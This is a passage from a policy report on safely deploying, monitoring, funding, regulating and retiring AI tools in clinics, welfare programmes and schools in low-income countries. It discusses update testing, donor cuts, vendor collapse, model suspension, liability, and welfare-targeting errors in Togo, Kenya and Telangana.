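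If a third of the cases differ, each clinician has about 120 pairs to read. At 15 minutes a pair, reading them takes 30 hours, which fits easily within 90 days' notice.

The district accepts the new version only if it meets every one of these conditions:

- It gives fewer than eight more harmful replies than the old version.
- It stays within the limits that the markers set for the first test on dangerous doses and disguised illnesses.
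- Its share of red alerts is within a quarter of the old share, for example between 30% and 50% if it was 40%.
- Its replies are fast enough to pass the site check.

The limit of eight is a compromise between rejecting good updates and missing worse ones. Suppose both versions give harmful advice in 8% of cases, and half of those cases are the same. Chance alone would then produce a difference of eight or more about 6% of the time, so the district would rarely reject a good update. The test would almost certainly detect a doubling of the harm rate. A rise from 8% to 10% would go undetected about 60% of the time, so the monthly reviews have to continue after the switch. The district should use the new version in only four clinics for the first two weeks. The data officer should mark the date of the change on the control chart.

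Updates to tuberculosis software need a different test, best run by the national programme. The programme takes the X-rays of the last 1,000 people it screened and finds the threshold at which the new version would send as many people for testing as the old one did. It then counts how many people with confirmed tuberculosis score above each version's threshold. If the new version finds at least as many, the programme adopts it with the new threshold.

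The choice of confirmed cases can bias this test. If a programme gives sputum tests only to people the old version flagged, its records contain only cases the old version caught, so the new version cannot do better. Codlin and colleagues avoided this because radiologists, not the software, had decided who gave sputum. A programme can avoid it by using X-rays from before it had the software, or from patients whom clinics diagnosed because of their symptoms.

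A district that refuses an update can keep the old version only until the vendor retires it. It can ask the application's builder to adjust the instructions, try another company's model or go back to working without the tool. OpenAI sometimes sells continued access to a retired model on dedicated equipment, which a large donor might pay for but a district could not. The district should normally test an update before installing it, but it should install an urgent safety correction at once and retest within a week.

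### When the money stops

In January 2025 the United States froze most of its foreign aid, and it later ended many of the programmes the aid had funded. In Ethiopia, the cuts ended the contracts of 5,000 health workers and of 10,000 data clerks who kept track of HIV care, according to UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on HIV. In South Africa, US money had paid for some 15,000 workers in the HIV programme, including staff who typed clinic records into the national system. More than 8,000 of the 15,000 had lost their jobs by mid-2025.

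In both countries the software could keep running but become much less useful, because records soon become misleading when nobody enters data. Missing entries can make it look as if patients have stopped treatment. An AI tool that reads electronic notes would have the same problem. A district that budgets for the licence but uses a donor's clerks still depends on the donor.

The district's finance officer should therefore list every person, connection and supply that the tool needs, and who pays for each. A reserve of six months' running costs, about $71,000 in the example district, would give the district time to find another funder or close the service properly. The reserve should cover clerks and reviewers as well as the vendor's fees. If no new money arrives, the district should shut the tool down while it can still pay people to do so.

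### When the supplier stops

Babyl, the Rwandan arm of the British company Babylon Health, let patients consult nurses and doctors by mobile phone and used an AI chatbot to sort them by symptoms. *Digital Primary Health in Rwanda* (2026) says it reached 450 of the country's 510 primary care facilities. By the end of 2022 it reported 2.8 million users and 4,000 consultations a day, according to Telecare Aware's *Babylon Health files for US Chapter 7 bankruptcy*, and it had a ten-year agreement with the government and $2.2 million from the Gates Foundation.

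The parent company collapsed in August 2023. The EastAfrican's *UK firm Babylon's woes impact Rwandan healthcare* quotes the health ministry as saying it was in talks to keep the service going, but Babyl had ceased operations by September, according to allAfrica. If all its patients had gone to the 450 facilities instead, each facility would have had to see about nine more people a day.

Poor care doesn't seem to be why Babyl failed. ICTworks describes a study in which its clinicians prescribed 15% to 40% fewer unnecessary drugs to people trained to act as patients. *Digital Primary Health in Rwanda* attributes the closure, which it calls a halt for "system redesign," to a combination of poor integration with health centres, patients' difficulty with the technology and unsustainable financing. However, its interviews ended in January 2023, seven months before the bankruptcy. They are good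 evidence of what patients and staff found difficult, such as long delays and the lack of a smartphone, but not of why the service closed. Bankruptcy is the simpler explanation. Weak integration may still help to explain why no one rescued Babyl, since a service that health centres relied on every day would have been harder to let go.

An agreement with a local subsidiary gives little protection when the parent company runs out of money. Besides the handover clauses discussed earlier, a host can ask for the vendor's accounts each year and treat large losses as a reason to prepare for losing the service. Babylon lost $221 million in 2022, according to The EastAfrican, months before it collapsed.

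### When a government withdraws the model

Users can also lose access to a solvent vendor's models overnight. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* that, by several accounts, this was the first export control aimed at particular AI models. The government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disagreed that the finding justified a recall but complied.

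The order targeted users abroad, but Anthropic could not check nationalities quickly enough, so it switched the models off for everyone, including Americans. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order came at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, which was 11:21 p.m. in Kigali. General access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July. If the example district had relied on Fable 5, its clinics would have worked without it for 12 working days, or about 24,000 visits.

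Few clinics can have depended on Fable 5, because it had been public for only three days, and Anthropic's older models kept working. A district can therefore reduce its risk by waiting a few months before using a new model and by keeping a second model ready. The application's builder should set up the second model in advance, and the district should test it on the same 300 cases. A second model from another company also protects the district if the first company goes bankrupt. Only a model that the host or its ministry has already downloaded would protect the district against an order covering every company in one country.

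The redeployed model was slightly different. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a new safety filter blocks more harmless programming requests than before and passes blocked requests to an older model. Medical notes would seldom trigger a filter aimed at hackers, but the data officer should still run the 50 monthly test cases before reconnecting any model after a suspension.

### Working without the tool

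A fallback procedure works only if staff can still do the job themselves. The best-known evidence that they may lose this ability is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues. It compares colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel) done without AI before and after four Polish centres began using AI to detect adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In these examinations, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

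All 19 doctors were experienced, which makes the fall in their detection rate without AI more worrying, but loss of skill is not the only possible cause. The centres also did 734 examinations with AI in the later period, raising the total from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The detection rate with AI was 25.3%, also lower than before the AI arrived, which suggests that the patients or the workload had changed too. The study wasn't randomised, so it can't separate these causes.

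There is some reason to hope that staff gain skill by using an AI tool. Penda's officers made fewer of the mistakes that raise red alerts as they used AI Consult over the months, but they still had the tool, and their improvement might not last without it. A district can check this with a drill in which each clinic works for one half-day every three months while the tool runs with its output hidden. The data officer then compares the share of visits that would have raised a red alert with the share before the clinic started using the tool. If the share has risen, the staff need practice or retraining.

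Drills can cause treatment failures because clinicians work without seeing the tool's alerts. If the tool prevents five failures per 1,000 visits, as the Kenyan trial's adjusted estimate suggests, a full-day drill every month in all 40 clinics would cover 24,000 visits a year and cause about 120 failures. A half-day drill each quarter would cover 4,000 visits a year and cause about 20. A supervisor can prevent some of these failures by reading the hidden red alerts the same afternoon and phoning the clinic.

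During the drill, staff should also use the paper they would need in a real outage. Each clinic needs forms with the same headings as the screen, the national guideline on the wall and the phone number of a doctor who will answer. To cover an interruption as long as the one in June 2026, it needs 600 blank forms. Someone then has to type the important ones into the system, and typing all 600 would take 20 hours at two minutes each. A drill lets the clinic find out before a real outage that the forms have run out or the doctor's phone number has changed.

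Tuberculosis screening needs a different fallback. If staff went back to asking about symptoms, they would miss many cases, because 47.5% of the people with tuberculosis in the Vietnamese collection had no symptoms. They would find more by still taking X-rays, storing them and calling people back when the software is back, provided they write down a working phone number.

### Who does the work

No new profession is necessary, but each job needs a name beside it. The training times here are estimates.

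| Person | Job | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment engineer | Router batteries, voltage stabilisers, solar upkeep, replacing devices, returning to an earlier version | One week, with a refresher each year |
| Data officer | Checking retirement notices, running test cases, backups, opening the exported records | One week, then help by phone from the vendor |
| Clinician who reviews cases | Reading pairs of replies | The half-day practice session used for monthly reviews |
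| Head of each clinic | Drills, paper forms, switching to the fallback | Half a day |
| National programme | Retesting image readers, keeping the stored X-rays | A small permanent team |

The course for hospital technicians described earlier taught basic repairs in lessons of an hour or two, and the engineer's course could work the same way. Unplugging the router in a working clinic to see who does what would be a useful final exercise. The district also needs a deputy for each person, since the data officer may be on leave when the retirement notice arrives.

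The engineer can't do everything in person. In India, the SELCO Foundation helps health authorities run solar power in clinics, and Vinci and colleagues describe how health staff there report faults on a shared digital platform. The solar systems also keep essential equipment on separate circuits. A district could add the router and the tool's computer to the essential circuit once the refrigerator and the delivery room lights are covered.

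### Retiring a tool

A tool should go when its money runs out, when its advice fails the retest and nothing better is available, or when the reviews show that it no longer helps. The district should set a date at least three months ahead, unless the tool is dangerous, and spend the time on these steps:

1. The data officer makes a last export of the records and checks that it opens without the vendor's software.
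2. Each clinic holds two full drills on paper or with whatever replaces the tool.
3. The district tells staff and patients. A chatbot's phone number should keep answering for several months with a message that directs people to a clinic.
4. The engineer closes the accounts, wipes the devices and finds another use for them.
5. The vendor returns or deletes the patients' data and confirms this in writing.
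6. The clinics follow up every patient whom the tool flagged and who is still waiting for a test, a result or an appointment.

The last step is the easiest to forget. The district should print the list of waiting patients before anyone closes the accounts, because the list may exist only inside the tool.

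## Assigning responsibility where the regulator is weak

District staff can do most of the testing and monitoring, but they can't force a foreign company to disclose its test results or compensate a family. That usually takes a regulator or a court, and many countries receiving AI tools have regulators with little experience with medical devices.

### What a regulator does

Before a company can sell a medical device, the regulator's staff license the company, sort the product into a risk class, examine the evidence that it works, and approve or refuse it. After the sale they collect reports of harm, inspect companies, test samples and order recalls. *The WHO global benchmarking tool (GBT)*, from PAHO, WHO's office for the Americas, lists most of these jobs among the functions on which WHO assesses regulators.

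WHO gives each regulator a maturity level from 1 to 4. At level 1, a country has only some elements of a regulatory system. A level 2 regulator performs part of the essential work, a level 3 regulator has a stable and well-functioning system, and a level 4 regulator also keeps improving it.

In August 2026, Mozambique became the tenth African country to reach level 3. WHO's *Mozambique strengthens regulation of medicines and imported vaccines, boosting health protection* (2026) lists the other nine as Egypt, Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Tanzania and Zimbabwe. Kenya, where the AI Consult trial took place, is not among them. WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Progress report on the implementation of the Regional strategy* (2025) put 37 of the region's 47 countries at level 1. India is the only South Asian country at level 3 on a February list from DCVMN (2026), a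 network of vaccine makers, but the list covers WHO's South-East Asia region, which does not include Pakistan.

These ratings are for medicines and vaccines. South Africa's level 3, which WHO confirmed in August, is for vaccines, according to the South African Health Products Regulatory Authority (SAHPRA, 2026). SAHPRA had not individually assessed most of the more than 200,000 medical devices in use in the country, according to Spotlight's *Medical devices aren’t regulated in SA, but that is set to change* (2025).

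WHO assesses device regulation separately, using a version of its assessment first tried out in Kenya in July 2022 (Prat, 2024, *Regulatory Update from the World Health Organization*). In March 2026 it announced that Singapore was the first country to reach the highest level for devices (WHO, 2026). Senegal and Bhutan had assessed themselves with WHO's help (Prat, 2026, *World Health Organization Update*). *Updates from WHO* (Kijo, 2025) mentions a formal assessment of Nigeria's regulator in November 2024 but gives no result. WHO does not seem to have announced a device rating for any country in Africa or South Asia. If a donor's proposal mentions that a country's regulator is at level 3, the ministry should not take this as evidence that anyone there can judge software.

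### What a weak regulator can still do

**Relying on a stronger regulator.** Regulatory reliance means using another regulator's assessment when making one's own decision. The relying regulator remains accountable for that decision (SAHPRA, *Medical Devices Reliance Guideline*, 2025). WHO (2026) provisionally lists 12 device regulators whose work others may use, none of them in Africa or South Asia. BritCham Singapore's *Singapore revises healthcare AI guidelines, attains WHO top rating* names South Africa and Sri Lanka among the countries that use Singapore's approvals of devices or medicines to speed up their own.

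Reliance works well for diagnostic tests. Prat reports that 41 national regulators have joined a WHO scheme that shares its assessments with them, and that registering a test under it takes a median of 71 days. Reliance is harder for AI tools, because a foreign approval is weak evidence of local accuracy. A reviewer in Washington can check the vendor's software engineering and security on behalf of every country, but not how well the tool reads X-rays in Limpopo. The tuberculosis software CAD4TB, for example, needed very different thresholds in Bangladesh and South Africa.

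Some tools have no foreign approval to rely on. Muchangi (2025) reports that Kenya should accept authorisations from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) by December 2026 under its health agreement with the United States. But American law exempts some decision support software from FDA review if clinicians can check the reasons for its advice. A tool like AI Consult might therefore reach Kenya without review by any regulator.

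**Conditional permits.** South African law lets the health products regulator, SAHPRA, authorise unregistered products under certain conditions, and it used this power for COVID-19 and mpox tests. A regulator could give an AI tool a 12-month permit on condition that the host tests it locally, keeps logs and reports harm. If the permit expires automatically, a regulator with few staff doesn't have to act to stop a tool whose vendor has ignored the conditions. A good tool may also be shut off because nobody processed its renewal, so the regulator should make renewal due several months before the permit expires.

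Keeping a public register of the AI tools in use, listing each tool's version, the clinics using it, who pays for it and who is in charge of it, needs no technical judgement. If a country had 150 tools and a clerk spent an hour on each every three months, the register would take 600 hours a year, about a third of one job. When another country finds a fault in a tool, the ministry could use the register to see which clinics to phone. Vendors may not bother to register, but donors could refuse to pay for any tool that isn't on the list.

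**Joint assessment.** Countries can share the work of reviewing a product. The African Vaccine Regulatory Forum, a network of regulators and ethics committees, now reviews urgent clinical trials in 30 days, down from six months to a year, according to the WHO Regional Office for Africa. The same office warns that regional assessments of medical products are irregular because they depend on donors' money. The office's *African health ministers adopt new strategy to bolster medical regulatory systems* reports that its new ten-year strategy includes joint assessments and shared inspections, and that the African Medicines Agency, a continental body, has begun work. Such an agency could examine an LLM tool once for many countries, though each would still have to test it in its own clinics and languages.

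### What the rules require

Countries do not have to follow WHO's guidance on AI. Its 2021 guidance set out ethical principles, including that people should remain responsible for decisions and that patients should have a means of redress. Its 2024 guidance on large generative models recommends that governments assign an agency to assess these models, and that independent auditors check widely used ones after release and publish the results. Both recommendations depend on a country having a capable agency or being able to pay for one. *Governments must fund data, standards and governance before scaling AI* (Nkosi, 2026) reports that participants at a meeting during the 2026 World Health Assembly named incomplete regulation as one reason AI projects remain pilots.

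HealthAI, a non-profit organisation that helps governments regulate AI in health, runs a network (the GRN) for regulators and health ministries. *What is the GRN?* lists ten members, with only one in Africa (Zambia) and one in South Asia (India). None of the four countries named so far for Horizon1000 (Rwanda, Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria) is a member. Members get training, an assessment of their rules and an early-warning system for reports of harm. HealthAI gives no figures for how many warnings members have shared.

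HealthAI also opened its *Global Public Directory* of AI health products to the public on 18 November 2026. HealthAI says the directory includes only products that a national regulator has approved. The directory can help a ministry check a vendor's claim of foreign approval, but it leaves out software that needed no approval and doesn't replace a national list of what clinics are using.

Kenya, Rwanda and South Africa have all recently written rules for medical software or AI:

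- **Kenya:** In April 2026 The Star (2026) reported that the Pharmacy and Poisons Board, the country's medicines regulator, had published a guideline requiring makers of medical software to prove that it is safe and accurate before sale. However, Ouma (2026), in *Kenya tightens oversight of medical device software*, called the guidance a draft. In May Ngugi (2026), in *Kenya Pushes Clinical-Level Oversight for AI Tools in Healthcare*, described the board as still drafting rules for AI tools, with the strictest ones for those that diagnose or guide treatment. A host should ask the board which document is in force.
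- **Rwanda:** Rwanda FDA's *Guidelines for the Review and Approval of Software as Medical Devices (SaMD)* (2025) came out in December 2025, a month before the announcement of Horizon1000. The programme's tools would be an obvious early test of the guidelines.
- **South Africa:** SAHPRA's *Regulatory Requirements of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) is the most detailed of the three. A company must hold a licence, list its products and report any incident in which its tool harmed a patient or could have done so. SAHPRA can also ask whether a tool trained abroad works equally well on South Africans.

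For AI tools in its two highest risk classes, SAHPRA requires prior approval from Australia, Brazil, Canada, the European Union, Japan or the United States, or prequalification by WHO, a check on products that international agencies buy. This protects a regulator that can't review much by itself, but it puts local developers at a disadvantage. A company in Johannesburg would first have to seek approval abroad, even if it had excellent results from South African clinics. WHO prequalification is unlikely to help such a company, since the categories in WHO's *Prequalification of health products* (2026) include diagnostic tests and syringes but don't mention software.

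So far, most enforcement in South Africa has concerned companies. Spotlight reports that more than 2,500 hold licences and that some left the market as the requirements grew. SAHPRA has not begun registering AI products individually. It can threaten to suspend a company's licence, but a suspension might also cut off other products that hospitals need. None of the three regulators appears to have ordered a clinic to switch off an AI tool.

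### A child with meningitis

This invented case takes place in the example district, in a country whose courts follow English common law. A mother brings her ten-month-old daughter to a clinic, where about 20 people are waiting. The nurse types "hot 2 days, very sleepy, not feeding, malaria test negative." The AI tool shows a green tick, and the nurse sends the child home with paracetamol. Two days later a hospital diagnoses bacterial meningitis. The girl survives but loses her hearing.

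A baby who is very sleepy and won't feed needs urgent referral under standard guidelines for sick children, so both the nurse and the tool made a mistake. The vendor had updated the model a week earlier, and nobody in the district knows whether the old version would have caught the danger.

| Evidence | Who holds it | Why the family might not get it |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse's notes | The clinic | They probably can get it |
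| The tool's reply and the model version | The company that built the application | It may delete its logs after 30 days |
| The vendor's test results and details of the update | The model's developer, abroad | The developer treats them as trade secrets |
| Results of local testing and monthly reviews | The district | The district may never have done any |
| The decision to introduce the tool, and its terms | The ministry and the donor | The agreement may be confidential |

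The mother could sue for negligence. She would have to show that someone owed her daughter a duty of care, failed to meet it and caused the harm. The nurse clearly owed such a duty. Employers normally answer for their employees' negligence, so the family would probably sue the ministry as well. The ministry might itself be negligent if it introduced the tool without testing it. The family has to sue quickly. In Kenya, for example, people have only 12 months to sue the government for a civil wrong.

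The vendor probably owed the child a duty of care too, since it could foresee that bad advice would harm patients. Proving that it was careless would be difficult without its test results. Its lawyers could also dispute that it caused the harm. In the Kenyan trial, officers ignored the advice in 23% of red alerts, so the lawyers could argue that a red alert might not have changed the nurse's decision. Hearing loss from meningitis often begins within the first days of illness, so a court might decide that the girl would have gone deaf anyway.

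Product liability law can help because in some countries it doesn't require proof of negligence. South Africa's Consumer Protection Act makes producers, importers and distributors liable for harm from defective goods and counts software as goods. A claimant would still have to show that the AI tool was defective and caused the harm. A company that gave the tool away could argue that the Act covers only goods supplied for payment.

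Contract law gives the family least. The agreement is between the ministry, the vendor and perhaps the donor, so the mother usually can't enforce it. If the ministry pays her and tries to recover the money from the vendor, the contract may limit the vendor's liability to the past year's fees. In the example district, that would be $20,000 for the model. If the district used free credits, the limit could be close to zero.

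Even if the family gets past these difficulties, a vendor with no office in the country may not answer the claim, and the family may have to go to a court abroad to enforce a judgment against it. A donor may have legal immunity. In 2016 an American appeals court upheld the United Nations' immunity from claims by Haitians over a cholera epidemic that its peacekeepers had started. In 2024 Kenya granted the Gates Foundation immunity for its official acts, but the High Court suspended the immunity the following month after the Law Society of Kenya challenged it.

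That leaves the nurse, whose notes are still in the clinic, unlike the tool's reply, and record the danger signs she failed to act on. She shares the blame, but people tend to check less when software gives them advice, and a disciplinary hearing based only on her notes would not establish whether the update was at fault. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone," someone blamed for the failure of a system they only partly controlled.

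### How well incident reporting works

Reporting the girl's case would not compensate her family, but it could warn the district's other 39 clinics. The WHO Regional Office for Africa reports that by 2025, 85% of the 47 countries in its region had an authority with a legal mandate over devices, but only 25 countries regularly checked products already on the market. According to Kijo, WHO planned to help seven African countries assess their own market surveillance in September 2025.

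Counts of device incidents from poorer countries are scarce, so the best guide is the longer record for medicines. Ampadu and colleagues found in 2016 that African countries, with about 16% of the world's people, had supplied 0.88% of the reports in WHO's global database of suspected drug reactions. Lower use of medicines in Africa explains only part of the gap. The FDA receives more than two million device reports a year, which suggests how many problems people notice when reporting is routine.

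Under-reporting is also normal in rich countries. In 2006 Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies, mostly from such countries, and found that a median of 94% of adverse drug reactions went unreported. If the example district had the 50 serious cases of harm a year supposed earlier, and staff reported 6% of them, the regulator would hear of three. Reports about AI tools could be rarer still, because a nurse has to suspect the software before she can report it.

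Three reports are too few to estimate how often harm happens, but one may be enough to reveal a new fault. If the district sends each report to the vendor and to other districts with the same model version, somebody can run the girl's notes through the tool again that afternoon. Some regulators make such sharing difficult even for ordinary devices. Prat notes that many post their safety notices as PDF files, which are hard to collect automatically for the global database that WHO is building.

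The report should be easy to make. A text message like those that Ugandan health workers send through mTrac could give the date, the clinic and a few words about what went wrong. Staff will report their own mistakes only if their managers don't use the reports to punish them.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it would do for the girl's family | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Named responsible officer | Someone has to save the logs and answer the mother's questions | The officer may take the blame without having the power to fix anything |
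| Donor co-liability | The family can claim from an organisation with money | Donors may take their tools elsewhere |
| Insurance | A successful claim gets paid | Insurers have little claims history on which to base a price |
| Compensation fund | The family gets money without proving fault | Vendors have less reason to fix their tools if others pay |
| Compulsory incident reports | Other families get a warning | Staff may hide mistakes, and the regulator may not read the reports |
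| Patient complaint route | The mother can start an inquiry without a lawyer | She may not know that the clinic used AI |
| Independent audit | An outsider may find the fault before she falls ill | Few people are qualified, and the next update can make the results out of date |

Naming the officer is the cheapest remedy and should come first. The officer can be the person with written authority to switch the tool off. Within a day of a suspected case, the officer should save the tool's reply, the nurse's notes and the model version. To keep the officer from becoming another scapegoat, the ministry should state in writing that it remains legally responsible and give the officer a budget for reviews.

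Donor co-liability is the most contentious option. Supporters can argue that the donor often chose the tool and the launch date, and may be the only party with money that local courts can reach. Donors can reply that they don't treat patients, and that a charity facing unlimited claims will fund something safer. Both arguments are reasonable, and limited liability may satisfy both sides. The donor would be liable only for decisions it controlled, such as insisting on a launch before local testing, and only up to an agreed share of its grant. For this to work, a donor with legal immunity would have to waive it in the agreement.

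A compensation fund suits the girl's case best, because nobody can prove that the tool caused her deafness. During the COVID-19 pandemic, COVAX, the international vaccine-sharing scheme, set up such a fund for people in 92 poorer countries who had serious reactions to its vaccines. Claimants didn't have to prove fault, but those who accepted a payment gave up the right to sue. An AI fund would be harder to run because diagnoses are also missed without software, so assessors would have to accept claims where the tool's advice was clearly wrong and probably contributed to the harm.

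The cost of a fund depends on the rate of harm, which nobody has measured. If the fund paid $5,000 for each of the 50 cases a year assumed for the district, it would need $250,000 a year, or 50 cents a visit, nearly twice the full cost of the tool. If only one family in ten claimed, it would need 5 cents a visit. Families bear the harm whether or not a fund exists, so the higher figure is not in itself an argument against having one. If a donor could not afford to compensate the people its tool harmed, the ministry should ask whether the tool's benefits are large enough to justify using it.

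Insurance spreads the cost of rare claims, and Rwanda has a law requiring health professionals to carry liability insurance. But some American insurers asked regulators in 2025 for permission to exclude AI claims from business policies, so a clinic should check that its policy covers advice from software.

Patients can complain through a channel they already trust, such as a clinic committee or a free phone number. The clinic should post a notice in the local language saying that staff use AI, because patients can't complain about a tool they don't know about. Someone outside the clinic should handle the complaints, since a mother who complains may have to bring her daughter back to the same nurse.

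An audit could be affordable if a university did the work. Reading the records of 690 randomly chosen visits, enough to estimate the harm rate fairly precisely, would cost about $3,700 at the Rwandan price for a doctor's answer. Neither the vendor nor the donor should choose the auditors, and the auditors should publish their findings.

Laws can also make it easier for families to get evidence. A European Union directive on defective products lets courts presume that a product was defective if the company fails to disclose evidence the court has ordered. The directive covers software and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. A similar rule elsewhere would give vendors a strong reason to keep their logs. Until a country adopts such a rule, it can require every foreign vendor to have a licensed local representative who accepts legal claims, so that families can at least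 sue someone in local courts.

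## Using the same steps in farming, education and welfare

About half of the Gates Foundation's billion-dollar pledge will go to education and farming, and several governments already use AI to decide who receives cash or food. Medicine has some safeguards even where capacity is thin. A regulator has at least some power over devices, a nurse usually sees the advice before the patient does, and registers record admissions and deaths. Few countries license welfare formulas, chatbots that teach English or rain forecasts sent by text. Amnesty International's *New technologies in automated social protection systems can threaten human rights* (2024) describes a "regulatory vacuum" around welfare software in the Indian state of Telangana. Schools at least have teachers and exams, and rain gauges show whether a forecast was right, but a welfare office may have no comparable check.

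### Choosing cash recipients in Togo

When COVID-19 lockdowns stopped many people in Togo from working in 2020, the government had no register showing who was poor. Its cash programme, Novissi, first paid informal workers around the capital, using voter registrations to identify them. For a rural phase later that year, the programme had enough money for 29% of people in the 100 poorest cantons, the country's smallest administrative units.

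Researchers helped the government choose aid recipients. Interviewers phoned 8,915 mobile subscribers and asked about their possessions and living conditions. A model learned which patterns of phone use went with poverty, then used the phone companies' records to score other subscribers. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) compares this model with other ways of choosing recipients. The table shows the share of the poorest 29% that each method would have missed.

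| Rule for choosing recipients | Rural programme | Nationwide simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Phone model | 53% | 50% |
| Poorest occupations first | 59% | 48% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |
| Informal workers, Novissi's first rule | 78% | 76% |
| Proxy means test | No data | 37% |

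A proxy means test estimates a household's income from what it owns and how it lives. Togo had no recent data to build one, and the 37% figure is for a perfectly calibrated test, so a real one would do worse. Of the rules Togo could use in the rural programme, the phone model worked best, but it still missed more than half of the poorest people. In a nationwide programme, paying farm workers would have worked slightly better than the phone model.

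The 53% also leaves out some failures. The researchers tested the model only on phone subscribers, and in rural Togo 33% of women had a phone, compared with 71% of men. The model did not wrongly exclude women more often than men, so an audit of the model alone would have missed this gap. About 40% of eligible people tried to register, and 72% of those succeeded, after four attempts on average. If these losses were independent of the model's errors, about one in seven of the poorest would have received money. The two probably overlap, so the true share may be higher.

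The model also lost accuracy quickly. When the model or the phone data was about 18 months old, the share of recipients who were really poor fell by 10–14%, which cancelled most of the advantage over choosing recipients by location. A ministry that wants to reuse such a model should budget for a new survey each time, just as a tuberculosis programme has to recheck its threshold after an update.

### Kenya's health insurance premiums

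A private consortium controls the computer system of Kenya's Social Health Authority, which charges informal workers according to their estimated income. Households answer questions about things like their roof, toilet and radio, often with a volunteer's help, and a proxy means test turns the answers into a premium.

In May 2026 three newsrooms published an investigation of this formula. The authority released the list of questions they had requested only after they complained to the Ombudsman. Africa Uncensored's *SHA's flawed AI system overcharges those with least* (2026) describes how the reporters used the list and the survey data behind the formula to rebuild and test it. The rebuilt formula overestimated the incomes of poor households and underestimated those of rich ones. Even with adjustments that consultants had proposed just before the launch in October 2024, it significantly overcharged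 more than half of poor households. Some that should have paid the minimum of 300 shillings a month (a little over $2) got bills of 800 or more.

Any formula of this type has the same tendency, because the questions explain only part of the difference between households and the rest of each estimate falls back on the average. For a standard regression, the prediction that households with a given income receive is, on average, roughly:

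*predicted income* = *M* + *R*² × (*Y* − *M*)

Here *M* is the average income, *Y* is the household's real income and *R*² is the share of the variation that the questions explain. The means test used as the benchmark for Togo's rural programme explained about 48% of the variation in spending. If Kenya's explained the same share and the average income were 30,000 shillings, households earning 10,000 would be predicted to earn 20,400 on average, and those earning 100,000 would be predicted to earn 63,600. Better questions would reduce the error, and a government can also correct for it by charging the minimum to everyone with a low prediction.

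The designers of Kenya's system had to decide who would bear its errors. David Khaoya, a health economist who worked on an early version, told the reporters that the government chose to assess the rich correctly, even if that meant overcharging the poor. He argued that a rich person whose bill is too low will never complain, while a poor person whose bill is too high can appeal. He is surely right about the rich, but many poor people may not appeal. In Togo, most eligible people never tried to register even for free cash, and appealing against a formula is harder. Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026) describes a pregnant woman in Nairobi, Florence Atieno, whose appeal through an automated line failed without explanation.

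The consultants, from IDinsight, had warned that the survey was out of date and had very little data from the poorest areas. They recommended giving people a way to contest their premiums and would not guarantee that their own adjustments would improve the model.

The authority replied that its formula is fair and that it will keep refining it. It also said that 92% of informal households have premiums of 850 shillings or less (Nyambura, 2026, *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums*). Even if that is true, it doesn't answer the complaint, because the 92% would include a household that is billed 800 shillings but should pay 300. The reporters tested a copy of the formula, and academics at three universities reviewed their work. The authority could settle the matter by visiting a random sample of households and publishing their real incomes beside their premiums.

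Telangana's experience shows how slowly a court can repair such errors. In April 2022 the Supreme Court of India (2022) told the state to check in person every ration card it had cancelled, after a petitioner complained that 1.9 million households had lost theirs without a hearing. A ration card entitles a household to subsidised food. The state also uses a system called Samagra Vedika, which combines government databases to judge who qualifies, and one family lost its food because the system wrongly listed it as owning a car. A state official, Jayesh Ranjan, told Al Jazeera that the old in-person checks depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption, as the Pulitzer Center records. That is a fair criticism, but The Reporters' Collective's *A poor woman is declared rich, a living man dead* reports that the state wrongly denied food to more than 15,000 people. One widow, Bismillah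 Bee, had waited over seven years for her rations. Officials eventually accepted that the system was wrong about her, then refused her for another reason.

### An AI tutor in Nigeria

In Edo State, Nigeria, World Bank researchers randomly assigned first-year senior secondary pupils either to after-school English sessions with Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, or to a comparison group. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, by De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, reports that after six weeks the pupils with Copilot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a test of English, knowledge of AI and digital skills. The gain in English alone was 0.23, which would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile. The English figure is the better guide, since pupils who use an AI tool for six weeks will know more about AI.

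De Simone and colleagues equate the gain with 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling. The comparison is striking partly because it implies that pupils normally gain only 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations a year.

According to ICTworks, teachers in the trial opened each chatbot session with a suggested prompt, helped pupils as they worked and led a short reflection at the end. The comparison pupils seem not to have had extra lessons, so the result combines the effects of the software, the teachers and the additional study time. A ministry that copied the software but not the teachers would be introducing something the trial didn't test. Giving some schools the same sessions with textbooks instead would be a cheaper way to learn how much the software adds.

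The World Bank published the trial's data and code in December 2025, so other researchers can check the analysis. Neither the bank nor the state seems to have published later test scores for these pupils or said whether the sessions continued. Microsoft has since moved Copilot to newer models, which are probably better tutors, but a school starting today would need to test them with its own pupils.

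Schools already hold exams, which makes an AI tutor easier to monitor than most clinic tools. A district could choose at random which schools get the tutor and compare their exam results with those of the other schools, provided pupils sit the exam without it. Exams won't reveal some problems, such as the tutor giving a distressed child bad advice. To look for these, a teacher from another school could read a hundred randomly chosen conversations a month, with names removed, and report anything dangerous the same day.

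### Monsoon forecasts for Indian farmers

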